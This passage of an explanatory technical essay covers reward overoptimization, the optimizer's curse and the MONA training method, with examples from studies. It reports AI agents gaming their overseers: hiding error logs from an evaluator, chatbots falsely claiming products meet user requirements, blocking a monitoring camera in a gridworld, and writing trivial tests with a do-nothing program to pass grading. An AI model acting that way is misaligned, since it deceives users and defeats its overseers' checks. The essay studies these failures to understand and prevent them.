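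They prove that at least one of these must occur whenever the policy that looks best to the evaluator is not among the truly best ones, and the truly best policy is not among those that look best. In that case, the policy that looks best has a higher apparent value and a lower true value than the truly best policy. By the equation above, its overestimation minus its underestimation must then be higher, so its overestimation is higher, its underestimation is lower, or both. Higher overestimation combined with the higher apparent value is deceptive inflation, and lower underestimation combined with the lower true value is overjustification.

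Lang and colleagues illustrate this with an agent that installs software while an evaluator reads the log. The agent can attempt a difficult installation and hide any error messages. If the log is silent, the evaluator can't tell whether the agent hid a failure or never tried. An evaluator who rarely suspects hidden failures will rate silent logs too highly, and the agent learns to hide its errors.

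In another example, a successful installation normally leaves no message, so a silent log could mean that the agent succeeded or that it skipped the job. The best choice is to install the software with normal logging. In a small simulation, two evaluators wanted the same thing but interpreted silent logs differently. One was 90 percent sure that a silent log meant success, and this excessive trust led to deceptive inflation, with the agent learning to skip the installation. The other was only 10 percent sure and trusted silent logs too little. This led to overjustification, in which the agent learned to install the software but produce a long, detailed log that the evaluator would have preferred not to read.

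The theorem assumes that the same events always produce the same log and that the evaluator interprets a given log the same way throughout training. The evaluator chooses between pairs of logs with some randomness, but tends to prefer the one that seems better. The theorem also assumes unlimited feedback and a training method that treats this feedback as if the evaluator had seen everything. The result would not hold for an ideal Bayesian evaluator who knew exactly how the agent behaves, because such an evaluator would estimate the average value correctly. An evaluator who noticed that the agent had begun to hide errors could also become more suspicious of silent logs. The theorem doesn't quantify how much value is lost.

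An agent can meet the definition of deceptive inflation because training made a certain command more likely, even if the agent doesn't represent the evaluator at all, since the definitions don't depend on what the agent intends or believes.

### Satisfied customers and bad purchases

In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) measured how much satisfaction and true value can differ. They trained chatbots to advise simulated users on shopping, restaurants and online courses. In each conversation, the user had a requirement, such as a television with 8K resolution, and a choice of three options. The chatbot could see a table of each option's features, but the user had to ask about them.

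The chatbots were Llama models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. A Llama model with 70 billion parameters played the user, who made a decision after talking to the chatbot and then compared the service with that of another conversation. Liang and colleagues collected 11,000 of these comparisons for each setting and trained the chatbots on them. They scored the true value of a decision as follows:

- 0 if the user chose nothing.
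- −1 if the chosen option did not meet the requirement.
- Otherwise, the price of the cheapest suitable option divided by the price the user paid, so that the best possible score is 1.

When feedback came right after the conversation, satisfaction rose during training while true value fell. In the shopping setting, the smaller chatbot ended with an average satisfaction of 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1, but an average true value of −0.71. Since no purchase can score below −1, at least 71 percent of users must have bought something that didn't meet their requirement. The chatbot had learned, for example, to claim that televisions had 8K resolution when none did. The same pattern appeared in the restaurant and course settings.

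A satisfaction rating at the end of a conversation is a value forecast, because the user doesn't yet know how the purchase will turn out. The rating also depends on information from the chatbot, so the chatbot can cause errors in the forecast. More ratings of this kind would not have helped, because the simulated users made the same mistake whenever they believed the same false claim.

Liang and colleagues then let the simulated user find out whether the product met the requirement before giving feedback. They call this Reinforcement Learning from Hindsight Simulation. It raised the average true value to 0.18, with an average satisfaction of 0.41. When the small chatbot model simulated the outcomes itself, less accurately, true value still reached 0.12. Errors in the simulated outcome did not depend on what the chatbot had told the user, so the chatbot could not raise its reward by making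 them worse. (Rewarding outcomes does carry the risk of multi-step reward hacking that MONA is designed to avoid.)

They also tested the larger chatbot on 200 people, who shopped in ten of the scenarios and rated the service on a scale from 1 to 5, both before and after learning whether their purchase was suitable:

| Feedback used in training | Rating before outcome | Rating after outcome | True value | Regretted their decision |
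|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate | 3.74 | 2.65 | −0.16 | 64% |
| Hindsight | 3.69 | 3.71 | 0.43 | 23% |

People rated the two chatbots almost equally before they knew the outcome. For the chatbot trained on immediate feedback, these ratings had no significant correlation with true value, so the developers could not have used them to find the bad conversations. The purchases were hypothetical, and people had to depend on the chatbot for information that real shoppers could often look up elsewhere, so the size of the gap may not carry over to other kinds of advice.

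*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* reports that language models trained on simulated user feedback reliably learned to manipulate and deceive users to win their approval. Shapira and colleagues cite a 2025 account in which OpenAI blamed a regression in a deployed model's behavior on giving too much weight to short-term preference signals in training.

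## Why a forecaster that tests well can still mislead

Before training an agent on the engineer's forecasts, the hospital's developers would probably test them. They could compare the forecasts for a few hundred finished steps with how much each step helped, and find that the engineer was usually close. But this test measures the average error on steps that people used to propose. Training changes which steps the agent proposes, and the engineer may be much less accurate about the new ones.

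Suppose 1 percent of past steps were complete rewrites, which the engineer overrates by five days. Errors on all other steps average zero, with an SD of half a day. The root-mean-square error over past steps is then

$$\sqrt{0.99\times0.5^2+0.01\times5^2}\approx0.7\text{ days}$$

which looks good. Now the developers train an agent on these forecasts, with a KL penalty of strength $\beta=1$ day. If rewrites are really worth the same as other steps, the overestimate multiplies their odds by $e^5\approx148$, and their share rises from 1 to 60 percent. The engineer's judgment hasn't changed, but the root-mean-square error on the agent's proposals is 3.9 days.

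A kind of action that makes up a share $q$ of the test cases adds only $q$ times its own mean squared error to the overall mean squared error. Its root-mean-square error can therefore be up to $1/\sqrt q$ times the overall one, which is ten times for a share of 1 percent and a hundred times for a share of 1 in 10,000. The test puts no limit on the error for actions that never occurred in it.

### A good fit and a worthless recommendation

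*Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin, 2026) studies this problem in fields such as pricing and healthcare. Researchers there often fit a model to historical data, choose the decisions with the best predicted outcomes, and use the same kind of model to estimate how much those decisions will help.

Their simplest example has a single treatment $t$ between 0 and 1. In the hospital project, $t$ might be the share of the old code that a step replaces. Replacing more code saves more time, up to a point $t_0$. Beyond it, the agent starts replacing code that the hospital's other systems depend on, and the benefit falls back to zero:

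$$f^*(t)=\begin{cases}y_{\max}\,t/t_0 & \text{if } t\le t_0\\ y_{\max}\,(1-t)/(1-t_0) & \text{if } t>t_0\end{cases}$$

The historical data are as good as possible: unlimited, free of noise and spread evenly over all values of $t$. An analyst fits a straight line through the origin, and least squares gives the slope

$$\hat\beta=\frac{\mathbb{E}[t\,f^*(t)]}{\mathbb{E}[t^2]}=\frac{(1+t_0)\,y_{\max}/6}{1/3}=\frac{(1+t_0)\,y_{\max}}{2}$$

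Since the line slopes upward, the analyst recommends $t=1$. The predicted benefit there is $(1+t_0)\,y_{\max}/2$, and the true benefit is zero.

The line nevertheless fits well. With $\epsilon=1-t_0$, its mean squared error is $\epsilon(4-\epsilon)\,y_{\max}^2/12$, which approaches zero as $t_0$ approaches 1. If the maximum benefit is ten days and $t_0=0.99$, the root-mean-square error is 0.58 days and the line explains 96 percent of the variation in outcomes. It predicts a saving of 9.95 days at $t=1$. Past steps saved an average of five days, so the recommendation appears to double the benefit but actually eliminates it.

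A real outcome would rarely drop so suddenly. Bastani and colleagues needed the sudden drop because their example has only one dimension. Real decisions depend on many characteristics at once, so there are many more rare combinations where a model can be wrong without much effect on its average accuracy.

### When the rare option looks better

A more flexible model could fit the cliff, but flexible models need regularization, which pulls estimates toward zero where there is little data. The paper's second example shows that this can create a false gain even when the model can represent the truth exactly.

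Suppose an agency places refugees in city A or city B. Each person has a score $x$, with a mean of 0 and an SD of 1, that summarizes characteristics such as language skills. The outcome is $bx$ plus noise in both cities, so no placement policy can improve the average. The analyst doesn't know this and fits a model in which the effect of $x$ may differ between the cities:

$$\text{prediction}=\begin{cases}\beta_2\,x & \text{in city A}\\ (\beta_2+\beta_3)\,x & \text{in city B}\end{cases}$$

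The full model also has a term for the city itself, and its estimate is correctly about zero. Almost all past refugees went to B. Their outcomes show that $\beta_2+\beta_3=b$ but give almost no information about how to divide $b$ between the two coefficients. Ridge regression, a common form of regularization, penalizes the sum of the squared coefficients, which is smallest when each equals $b/2$. The model therefore correctly predicts $bx$ in B but predicts only $bx/2$ in A.

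For someone with $x=-1$, the predicted outcome is $-b$ in B and $-b/2$ in A. City A looks better for everyone with a negative score because the model has pulled their bad outcomes there halfway to zero. If the agency sends those people to A, the predicted average gain is

$$\frac b2\;\mathbb{E}\big[-x\,\mathbf 1(x<0)\big]=\frac{b}{2\sqrt{2\pi}}\approx0.20\,b$$

where $\mathbf 1(x<0)$ is 1 for negative scores and 0 otherwise. The true gain is zero.

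This is consistent with the proof that a Bayesian with the right prior expects no disappointment. Ridge regression corresponds to a prior that treats both coefficients as equally likely to be large, and here that prior is wrong. More data would eventually correct for this if A kept receiving a fixed share of refugees. But in the formal result, A's share shrinks as the dataset grows, so the prediction error goes to zero while the false gain stays above about $0.13\,b$.

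### Why the usual checks miss the error

Sample splitting is the standard defense against selecting on sampling noise, and in A/B tests cross-fitting removed much of the bias. It works there because each version's average result is an unbiased estimate that requires no model. When a model has to estimate unobserved outcomes, a second model trained on fresh data can have the same error as the first. In the first example, both halves of the data give the same line, and in the second, both halves divide $b$ evenly. Bastani and colleagues show that the bias remains even when every stage of choosing and evaluating uses separate data.

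The usual calibration check can miss the problem because it pools common and rare actions that have similar forecasts. In the code-replacement example, the highest tenth of forecasts average 9.45 days and the true benefits of those steps average 9.09, so a calibration chart with ten groups would look fine, even though the top group contains all the disastrous steps. A Bayesian's best guess is right on average given everything known about an action, including what kind it is, which is a much stronger property than calibration.

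In both examples, the historical assignment was random, so people who received a treatment didn't differ systematically from those who didn't. But even with random assignment, too few people may have received the rare treatment for a model to learn its effect.

To see how common the problem might be, Bastani and colleagues searched ten years of the journal *Management Science*. A language model screened the titles and abstracts of 875 papers, and the researchers read the 111 that seemed relevant. They found 55 that estimated a model, optimized a decision with it and reported the improvement, and 53 of these based the reported improvement on predicted outcomes. In 35, the same model chose the decision and evaluated it. Many gave no justification, while 25 cited the model's accuracy, 19 its stability and 7 its calibration. The survey shows that the methods could have produced the reported gains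 without any real improvement, but not that the gains were false.

### Refugee placement

Placing refugees was a natural test case because governments had begun to use such models. Research teams had proposed matching refugees to locations by predicted employment in 2018 and 2021, and estimated from past data that this would raise employment by 22 to 75 percent. Bastani and colleagues built a simulation that resembled the American data but made improvement impossible. Each refugee's chance of finding work was

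$$\tfrac12\,(\text{effect of the refugee})+\tfrac12\,(\text{effect of the location})$$

When every location is full, moving people around doesn't change the sum of these chances. The simulation trained models on 33,000 refugees, used them to place 1,000 new ones in 43 locations, and repeated the placement 250 times. The 2018 team's method falsely predicted that employment would rise by around 60 percent. Two other types of model gave smaller false gains. Retraining the models on resampled data, as the 2021 team had done to check its results, removed most of the false gain for one type, reduced it for another and didn't help the third.

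Inverse probability weighting (IPW) avoided the bias by using only the refugees who happened to go where the new policy would have sent them, and giving more weight to those whose placement was less likely. These outcomes are real, but there are few of them. With 43 equally large locations, only about 23 of 1,000 refugees would match by chance. The IPW estimates were right on average but too noisy to show whether a policy worked. Bastani and colleagues consider this "medium data" case the most dangerous, because there is enough data to make a model look accurate but not enough to check the choices it leads to.

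The team behind the 2018 proposal learned of the criticism before publication and reanalyzed its own American data. Bansak, Paulson and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness of Refugee-Matching Gains to Off-Policy Evaluation Choices*, used IPW and augmented IPW, which starts from the model's predictions and corrects them with the matched refugees. The original policy's estimated gains over an employment rate of 33.7 percent were:

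| Method | Gain in points (95% interval) | Gain with small locations combined |
|---|---|---|
| Model's own predictions | 13.2 | 12.5 |
| IPW | 14.2 (−0.4 to 28.8) | 17.7 (4.2 to 31.1) |
| Augmented IPW | 9.6 (−4.5 to 23.6) | 14.6 (1.4 to 27.7) |

Bansak and colleagues conclude that the winner's curse did not drive their original results. They suggest that their heavily regularized models may have understated the differences between locations. The new estimates make a real gain more likely but can't confirm its size. The first IPW interval includes both no gain and a gain twice as large as predicted. Both sides can be right, because the simulation showed that the original method would report a gain whether or not there was one, but it didn't show that the real policy failed.

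A randomized trial in Switzerland gives better evidence. Bansak, Hainmueller and colleagues (2026), in *AI-based matching improves refugee employment in a double-blind randomized trial*, followed 2,000 individuals and families whom the government placed between 2020 and 2023. Half were randomly assigned to receive a recommendation from the algorithm, and the other half received one that ignored predicted employment. The same regional quotas applied to both groups. The algorithm raised the share of months employed over three years from 22.3 to 24.5 percent (interval for the gain, 0.05 to 4.33 percentage points).

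The 2018 study predicted that matching would raise Swiss employment in the third year by 11 points, and the most comparable figure from the trial is 4.6. The trial had stricter quotas and used less information about each person, so the optimizer's curse need not explain the shortfall. For the policy the government actually used, the model predicted a gain of 3.0 points among people who arrived in 2022 and 2023, and the trial measured 3.9. The model also predicted a gain for people who arrived during the pandemic, but the trial found no clear effect. The model was trained on data from earlier labor markets, and its ranking of the most promising regions was a poor guide to where people found work during the pandemic. Forecasts can therefore hold up under selection, but in this case researchers needed a trial to find out when they did.

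### The rise and fall of the true score

Researchers can use reward models to track how a forecaster's accuracy declines as an agent optimizes against it. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton, OpenAI, 2022) measured this decline using a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human raters, who would have been too expensive. The gold model compared 100,000 pairs of responses. The researchers trained proxy models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on 90 percent of these comparisons and kept the rest for testing.

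They then optimized language models against the proxies in two ways. One was reinforcement learning. The other was best-of-N, which generates $N$ responses and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. The proxy score kept rising with more optimization, while the gold score rose, peaked and fell. With $d$ as the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, the gold score's gain followed

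$$R_{\text{best-of-}N}=d\,(\alpha-\beta d)\qquad\qquad R_{\text{RL}}=d\,(\alpha-\beta\ln d)$$

The coefficients $\alpha$ and $\beta$ (unrelated to the penalty strength) differ between the two methods. Broadly, $\alpha$ describes how much the gold score gains from optimization and $\beta$ how strongly further optimization reverses the gain. The gold score peaks at $d=\alpha/(2\beta)$ for best-of-N and at $d=e^{\alpha/\beta-1}$ for reinforcement learning. In best-of-N, the gain falls to zero at twice the peak distance. The researchers chose the best-of-N formula from data with $N$ up to 1,000, and it then predicted the results up to 60,000. Larger proxies and more training data gave higher gold scores and less decline.

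Gao and colleagues attribute the decline mainly to responses unlike those the proxy learned from. An ordinary test also includes few, if any, responses that rank as high for their prompts as the best of 60,000. The 10,000 test comparisons contained about 20,000 responses, so the expected number ranked that high is only about a third. A proxy could misjudge every such response with no noticeable change in its test accuracy.

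The gold model was only a stand-in for human judgment, and the experiments used GPT-3 models. Later studies found the same pattern in newer models but revised the account of when it appears.

### Later findings on overoptimization

A survey, *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), cites work that found the rise and fall inevitable for a broad class of selection methods. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) derives a condition for it on problems whose answers are either right or wrong. If the scores of correct and wrong answers follow normal distributions with means $\mu_c,\mu_w$ and SDs $\sigma_c,\sigma_w$, best-of-N first helps and later hurts when correct answers score higher on average but wrong answers vary more:

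$$\mu_c>\mu_w\quad\text{and}\quad\sigma_w>\sigma_c$$

The highest-scoring wrong answer catches up with the highest-scoring correct one at roughly

$$N^*=e^{g^2/2},\qquad g=\frac{\mu_c-\mu_w}{\sigma_w-\sigma_c}$$

If the mean scores differ by 1 and the standard deviations are 1 for correct answers and 1.25 for wrong ones, $N^*$ is about 3,000. A test with two or three answers per problem would make this reward model look worth using, even though wrong answers eventually get the top scores as the number of answers grows. If wrong answers' scores varied less than correct ones', selecting from more answers would keep helping.

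*Chasing the Tail* (2025) traces overoptimization mainly to errors among the highest-scoring responses. Performance may look acceptable after a little optimization and then collapse. In *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025), standard training sharply increased the share of outputs that the reward model's training data did not support. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes one such failure, in which a reward model had accidentally learned to give high scores to apologies and the policy kept apologizing until training collapsed.

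The 2022 study had found no simple rule for how the amount of training data affects the peak. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derive one from a simplified model. $M$ comparisons can cover at most $2M$ responses, and the policy has no information about the value of any others. At best, it can pick the best response among those covered. The values of responses are independent and normally distributed with an SD of $\sigma$, and a share $p$ of them is relevant to a given prompt. The gain over the starting policy is then at most

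$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\;\ln(1+2pM)\}}$$

where $K$ is the KL divergence the developers allow. Once $K$ exceeds the logarithm, moving further from the starting policy can't add true value, although the proxy score may keep rising.

To test this, they used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion, trained on $M$ comparisons, with $M$ ranging from 600 to 300,000. The peak gold score rose roughly linearly with $\sqrt{\ln M}$, which explained 95 to 99 percent of its variation, though $\ln M$ fit about equally well for the smallest proxies. Raising $M$ from 600 to 300,000 increases $\sqrt{\ln M}$ by only 40 percent, so collecting more ratings of ordinary responses is a slow way to make strong optimization safe.

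Reward models' scores on fixed sets of responses also poorly predict the results of training. In one group of nine strong reward models in *RewardBench 2* (2025), benchmark scores ranged from 49.8 to 68.5, but the policies trained on them with reinforcement learning all scored between 59.5 and 60.7. The reward model with the lowest benchmark score produced a slightly better policy than the one with the highest. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) compared three benchmarks' rankings of reward models with how well the models worked in reinforcement learning, and found rank correlations between 0.03 and 0.37, where 1 would be perfect agreement. *CriticHack* (2026) found that in robot training, a visual reward model's overall accuracy hid its mistakes on the cases that optimization made more common.

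### Auditing the actions the agent chooses

An overseer's record on ordinary actions is therefore weak evidence of how accurate its forecasts will be for the actions an optimized agent proposes. The hospital's developers should check the forecasts on a sample of the trained agent's proposals. Given the numbers at the start of this section, a random sample of twenty past steps would include a rewrite less than a fifth of the time, while twenty of the trained agent's proposals would include about twelve.

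Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, tested a version of this with small language models. In each of four rounds, they had a gold model compare responses from the latest policy and trained a new reward model on the results. Strong optimization pushed the gold score below zero after one round, but the score stayed positive at the same KL divergence after four. Keeping the comparisons from all rounds worked best. So did restarting each round from the original policy, because badly overoptimized policies were hard to repair. The improvement slowed after about three rounds, and some overoptimization remained. It isn't enough to audit the reward model once, because each new policy can reach errors that the previous one didn't.

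The developers would also have to interpret the results carefully, because even an engineer with no systematic bias overestimated the chosen step by an average of 1.09 days in the ten-step example. A shortfall of that size would be no surprise, but a shortfall of five days on rewrites would point to a bias toward rewrites. The sample should include some proposals that the agent passed over, since any underrated steps would probably be among them.

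Waiting for true values could take months. A more thorough assessment by other engineers would be faster, though they may share the first engineer's mistakes. If the developers wait for outcomes, they need a measure that the agent couldn't have influenced earlier, for example by writing easy tests.

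## How the error behaves over many steps

The hospital's agent makes hundreds of choices, and each one changes what it can do next. To choose well, it needs an estimate of how each step will affect the rest of the project. Under MONA, the overseer provides that estimate, whereas in ordinary reinforcement learning the agent can learn it from experience. Q-learning, a popular way to do this, bases the estimate for one step on the agent's highest estimate for the next. Both approaches favor overestimated steps, but they differ in how far the errors spread and whether anything corrects them.

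### One update in Q-learning

Q-learning keeps a number $Q(s,a)$ for each situation $s$ and action $a$. It is an estimate of the total reward the agent will collect if it takes that action and then acts as well as possible. When the agent takes action $a$, receives the reward $r$ and reaches a new situation $s'$, the algorithm makes the update

$$Q(s,a)\;\leftarrow\;Q(s,a)+\alpha\Big[r+\gamma\max_{a'}Q(s',a')-Q(s,a)\Big]$$

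The old estimate moves part of the way toward a target, $r+\gamma\max_{a'}Q(s',a')$, and the learning rate $\alpha$ determines how far. Only $r$ is an observed result, and the rest of the target is another estimate.

Suppose the agent speeds up a database query, which saves one day immediately. It now has four possible next steps, each of which would really save ten days over the rest of the project, but the agent's estimates are 6, 9, 11 and 14. With $\gamma=1$, the target is $1+14=15$, although the query was really worth $1+10=11$. If the agent's old estimate for the query was the correct 11 and $\alpha$ is 0.5, the update raises it to 13, which is two days too high.

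Thrun and Schwartz (1993), in *Issues in Using Function Approximation for Reinforcement Learning*, identified this effect as a major reason why Q-learning often failed in practice. They considered $n$ equally good next actions whose estimates have independent errors, spread evenly between $-\varepsilon$ and $\varepsilon$. The errors average zero, but the target is too high by an average of

$$\gamma\,\varepsilon\,\frac{n-1}{n+1}$$

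With five actions and $\gamma$ close to 1, that is about two thirds of the largest possible error. Thrun and Schwartz expected the effect to be strong in navigation, where several moves are often about equally good, and weaker in games that offer few good moves. Reinforcement learning researchers now usually call the effect maximization bias. *Double Q-learning for Value-based Deep Reinforcement Learning, Revisited* (Nagarajan, White and Machado, 2025) identifies it with Smith and Winkler's optimizer's curse.

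### A minimum size for the overestimate

Van Hasselt, Guez and Silver (2016), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning*, proved that under certain conditions the overestimate can't be smaller than a certain amount. Suppose that $m\ge2$ actions all have the same true value $V$, that the errors in their estimates add up to zero, and that the mean squared error is $C>0$. Then

$$\max_a Q(s,a)\;\ge\;V+\sqrt{\frac{C}{m-1}}$$

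Their proof is by contradiction, but there is a shorter one. Let $\varepsilon_a$ be the error for action $a$, let $M$ be the largest error, and let $d_a=M-\varepsilon_a$, which is never negative. Because the errors add up to zero, the $d_a$ add up to $mM$ and their squares add up to $mM^2+mC$. For numbers that aren't negative, the sum of the squares is at most the square of the sum, so

$$mM^2+mC\le m^2M^2$$

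which rearranges to $M\ge\sqrt{C/(m-1)}$.

The basic inequality for the optimizer's curse describes an average over many repetitions, but this bound holds for every set of estimates that meets the conditions, regardless of what caused the errors or whether they are independent. In the example with estimates of 6, 9, 11 and 14, the mean squared error is 8.5, so the highest estimate must be at least 1.7 days too high, and it is 4 days too high.

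The bound is exact only when every action but one is slightly overestimated by the same amount and the last is badly underestimated. This is why the bound shrinks as the number of actions grows, while the typical overestimate increases. For ten actions with $C=1$, the bound is 0.33, but independent normal errors with the same $C$ produce an average overestimate of 1.54. If one action is far better than the rest, or if all the estimates are too low, the bound's conditions fail and the highest estimate may not be too high.

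### How overestimates pass backward

The inflated estimate of 13 for the database query becomes part of the target for whatever step led to it. Suppose the estimates for the next step are already too high by $\delta_{\text{next}}$, and taking their maximum adds another $b$. The overestimate for the current step then approaches

$$\delta=\gamma\,(\delta_{\text{next}}+b)$$

Over many steps, the error levels off at $\gamma b/(1-\gamma)$, which is 19 times $b$ if $\gamma=0.95$ and 99 times $b$ if $\gamma=0.99$.

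The calculation assumes that the errors in the estimates stay the same size. If the algorithm stores a separate number for every situation and action, and tries them all often enough, its estimates converge to the correct values. Large problems have too many situations for that, so developers use a neural network or another method that generalizes from some situations to others, which can leave lasting errors. Thrun and Schwartz trained a simulated robot with a reward of 1 for reaching a goal. With one type of network, the learned values were frequently too high by 10 or more.

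Inflation that raised every estimate equally would not change the agent's choices, but the amount of inflation depends on what comes after each step. Suppose one step leads to a morning with ten options, another leads to a morning with only one, and every option is worth ten days. If the estimates have independent errors with an SD of one day, the average target is 1.54 days higher for the step that leads to ten options. An agent trained with Q-learning would tend to choose that step even if each of the ten options were worth a day less. According to van Hasselt and colleagues, the algorithm passes back wrong information about which situations are better than others.

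Long paths to a reward are especially vulnerable. If the only reward is 1 at the goal, being $i$ steps away is worth $\gamma^i$, so neighboring positions far from the goal have nearly the same value. Thrun and Schwartz calculated when an overestimate would make the first position on a path of length $L$ look better than the second, which is closer to the goal. To prevent this, the gap between their true values must be at least as large as the expected overestimate:

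$$\gamma^{L-1}-\gamma^{L}\;\ge\;\gamma\,\varepsilon\,\frac{n-1}{n+1}$$

For a path of 60 steps with five actions at each, no choice of $\gamma$ satisfies this condition unless $\varepsilon$ is below 0.0094, less than one percent of the reward at the goal. This is pessimistic because it assumes all actions at the next position are equally good.

A lower discount factor limits how far overestimates spread to earlier states. Wagenbach and Sabatelli (2022), in *Factors of Influence of the Overestimation Bias of Q-Learning*, tested this on a grid of nine squares, where each move before the goal earned either −12 or +10 at random. With $\gamma=0.95$, the starting square was worth 0.36, but Q-learning estimated its value at about 14.75. Lowering $\gamma$ to 0.6 reduced the overestimate from about 14.4 to 1.25. But the agent then gives less weight to distant rewards, which can prevent it from learning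 the best policy.

### Overestimates in Atari games

In a larger test, van Hasselt and colleagues trained a deep Q-network (DQN) on 49 Atari games. DQN combines Q-learning with a neural network that estimates the value of each possible action from the game screen. In every game, its average estimates exceeded the discounted rewards that its best policy collected. The games contained no randomness, so the errors came from the learning process.

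Overestimation did not always hurt performance. In Pong, the agent played optimally even though its estimates were slightly too high. But in Asterix and Wizard of Wor, scores fell when the estimates rose sharply.

To test whether the overestimates caused such losses, van Hasselt and colleagues changed only the update target. Their Double DQN, a form of double estimator, uses the current network to choose the next action and an older copy to estimate that action's value. This brought the estimates much closer to the true values. On a scale where random play scores 0 and a human tester scores 100, the median score rose from 93.5 to 114.7. When the games started from positions in a human expert's play, it rose from 47.5 to 88.4. The training settings had been tuned for the original DQN, so if anything the comparison favored it.

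Scores fell in some games, such as Centipede (from 63 to 21). But overall, the experiment is good evidence that maximization bias can damage an agent's choices as well as its predictions.

### One-step approval has no such chain

The MONA training rule doesn't take a maximum over the agent's later estimates. The engineer makes one forecast for the current step, and an overestimate of the next step doesn't automatically raise that forecast. MONA therefore lacks the chain of updates that inflates estimates in Q-learning.

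Maximization bias can still enter through the overseer. If the developers replaced the engineer with a model trained by Q-learning, the model's forecasts would contain this bias from the start. A person can also make this mistake, for example by imagining several ways to continue after a rewrite and valuing the rewrite by the most promising one.

An overseer can avoid the maximum by predicting what would happen if they carried on as usual. Farquhar and colleagues prove that this can still produce a good agent. If the approval reward equals the exact future reward that an expert would collect after each action, the one-step agent does at least as well as the expert, because at every step it takes the action that would be best if the expert then took over.

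### How disappointments add up

Even without this chain, a project can fall far short of its forecasts. In the ten-step example, where true values and errors both have an SD of one day, the chosen step is on average forecast to be worth 2.18 days more than an average step but is actually worth only 1.09 days more. Over 20 such mornings, the total gain is 21.8 days instead of the forecast 43.6, so the project falls about 22 days short. The average regret also adds up, from 0.45 days per morning to about 9 days.

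If the agent picked 20 steps at random, the forecast errors would mostly cancel out, and their total would average zero, with an SD of $\sqrt{20}\approx4.5$ days. When the agent picks the top-rated step each time, the total error averages 22 days, with an SD of about 3.7. On a single morning, the chosen step has a one in eleven chance of doing better than its forecast, but the chance that all 20 steps together do better than their combined forecast is practically zero.

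This calculation assumes that the engineer makes new errors each morning. At the other extreme, the agent might face the same ten kinds of step every day, with the engineer making the same errors about them each time. The average shortfall would still be 22 days, but the actual shortfall would depend on a single set of errors and so vary much more, with an SD of about 16 days. The project would have a one in eleven chance of beating its forecasts.

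Forecasts can be added in this way only if each one covers a single step's contribution. If the engineer instead forecast the whole project's final success every morning, the 20 forecasts would largely cover the same benefits, and adding them would count those benefits repeatedly.

The shortfall grows in proportion to the length of the project, so it remains half of the forecast value. This is an advantage of one-step approval over Q-learning, where overestimates from later steps can build up in the estimate for the first step and distort the choice made there.

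### The missing correction

Q-learning has one advantage over forecasts, because its target includes the reward that the agent actually received. Suppose the four steps with estimates of 6, 9, 11 and 14 are now the last steps of the project, so no later estimates enter the target. The agent takes the step it values at 14 and saves only ten days. With a learning rate of 0.1, the estimate drops to 13.6. If the agent keeps meeting the same situation, the estimate falls below 11 after 14 attempts, and the agent switches to another step. (The steps valued at 6 and 9 don't benefit from this correction unless the agent occasionally tries them, which is one reason why Q-learning agents usually take some random actions.)

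An agent trained only on forecasts gets no such correction. If the engineer rates the step at 14 every time, the agent earns a reward of 14 every time, however many days the step saves. The agent therefore becomes no less likely to propose the same kind of step, even if the results disappoint the hospital every morning.

Some information about outcomes can still reach the agent, because it also earns the instantaneous reward $r_I$ and the engineer sees the current state of the project each morning. If yesterday's rewrite broke the booking page, the engineer can rate repairing it highly. This helps the project recover, but the agent keeps the reward it earned for proposing the rewrite.

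The engineer could also learn from the failure and give the next rewrite a lower forecast. That would correct the agent's training, but it would make approval depend partly on outcomes the agent can influence, which MONA is designed to avoid.

A compromise is to let the agent optimize real rewards over several steps and use a forecast only for what comes after. Thrun and Schwartz similarly suggested basing the target in Q-learning on more observed rewards and fewer estimates. In MONA, however, each additional step gives the agent more opportunity to learn a multi-step hack.

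### Noisy forecasts in a gridworld

Farquhar and colleagues examined this trade-off in a simulated environment called Camera Dropbox. An agent moves around a grid of 16 squares and earns a reward of 1 for each box it pushes into a hole. A camera monitors the hole and ends the episode when it detects a box going in. The developers want the agent to push in only one of the two boxes, but the agent can use a box to block the camera's view and then push in both, which is a multi-step hack.

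The experimenters created the forecasts by calculating the exact value of each situation under a policy that behaves as intended, then adding normally distributed noise with a mean of zero. They also varied how many steps of reward the agent optimized before relying on the forecast.

With exact forecasts, the one-step agent behaved as intended, while agents that looked further ahead learned to block the camera. With noisier forecasts, the one-step agent failed at the task more often, and agents needed a longer horizon to perform well. Even when the noise was large, Farquhar and colleagues found a horizon at which the agent performed well without hacking. The range of safe horizons was wider in a variant where the agent needed more boxes to block the camera, because the hack then took more steps.

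The rewards help explain why noise was so damaging at short horizons. Each step reduces the reward by 0.01, so a square one step closer to the goal is worth only 0.02 more than a square one step farther away. In one comparison, the noisiest forecasts had errors with a standard deviation of 0.9. If those errors are independent, the better of two such squares gets the higher forecast only about 51 percent of the time. An agent that looks several steps ahead can find the reward for pushing in a box without relying on these forecasts at every move.

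Very noisy forecasts also led to more hacking than no forecasts did, probably because random errors sometimes favored squares on the way to blocking the camera. But without forecasts, the agent needed a longer horizon to solve the task.

In a separate experiment with exact forecasts, Farquhar and colleagues used MONA to train a neural network that initially always hacked, and it learned the intended behavior. Training with accurate forecasts can therefore remove hacking as well as prevent it.

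### Tests and loan applications

The other two MONA experiments used a language model, Gemini 1.5 Flash. In the first, test-driven development, the model writes both a program and the tests that grade it. Another model checks whether the tests are correct but, by design, not how much of the problem they cover.

With ordinary reinforcement learning, the agent learned to exploit this gap. For a sorting problem, it wrote ten identical tests that used an already sorted list, and then a program that returned its input unchanged. With MONA, which used the same rewards, the agent earned less reward during training but did better on separate, high-quality tests.

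The grader overrates narrow tests, since it gives them as much credit as thorough ones. The result shows that an incomplete forecast can be good enough if it doesn't rate the bad option higher. It doesn't cover graders that give narrow tests more credit than thorough ones.

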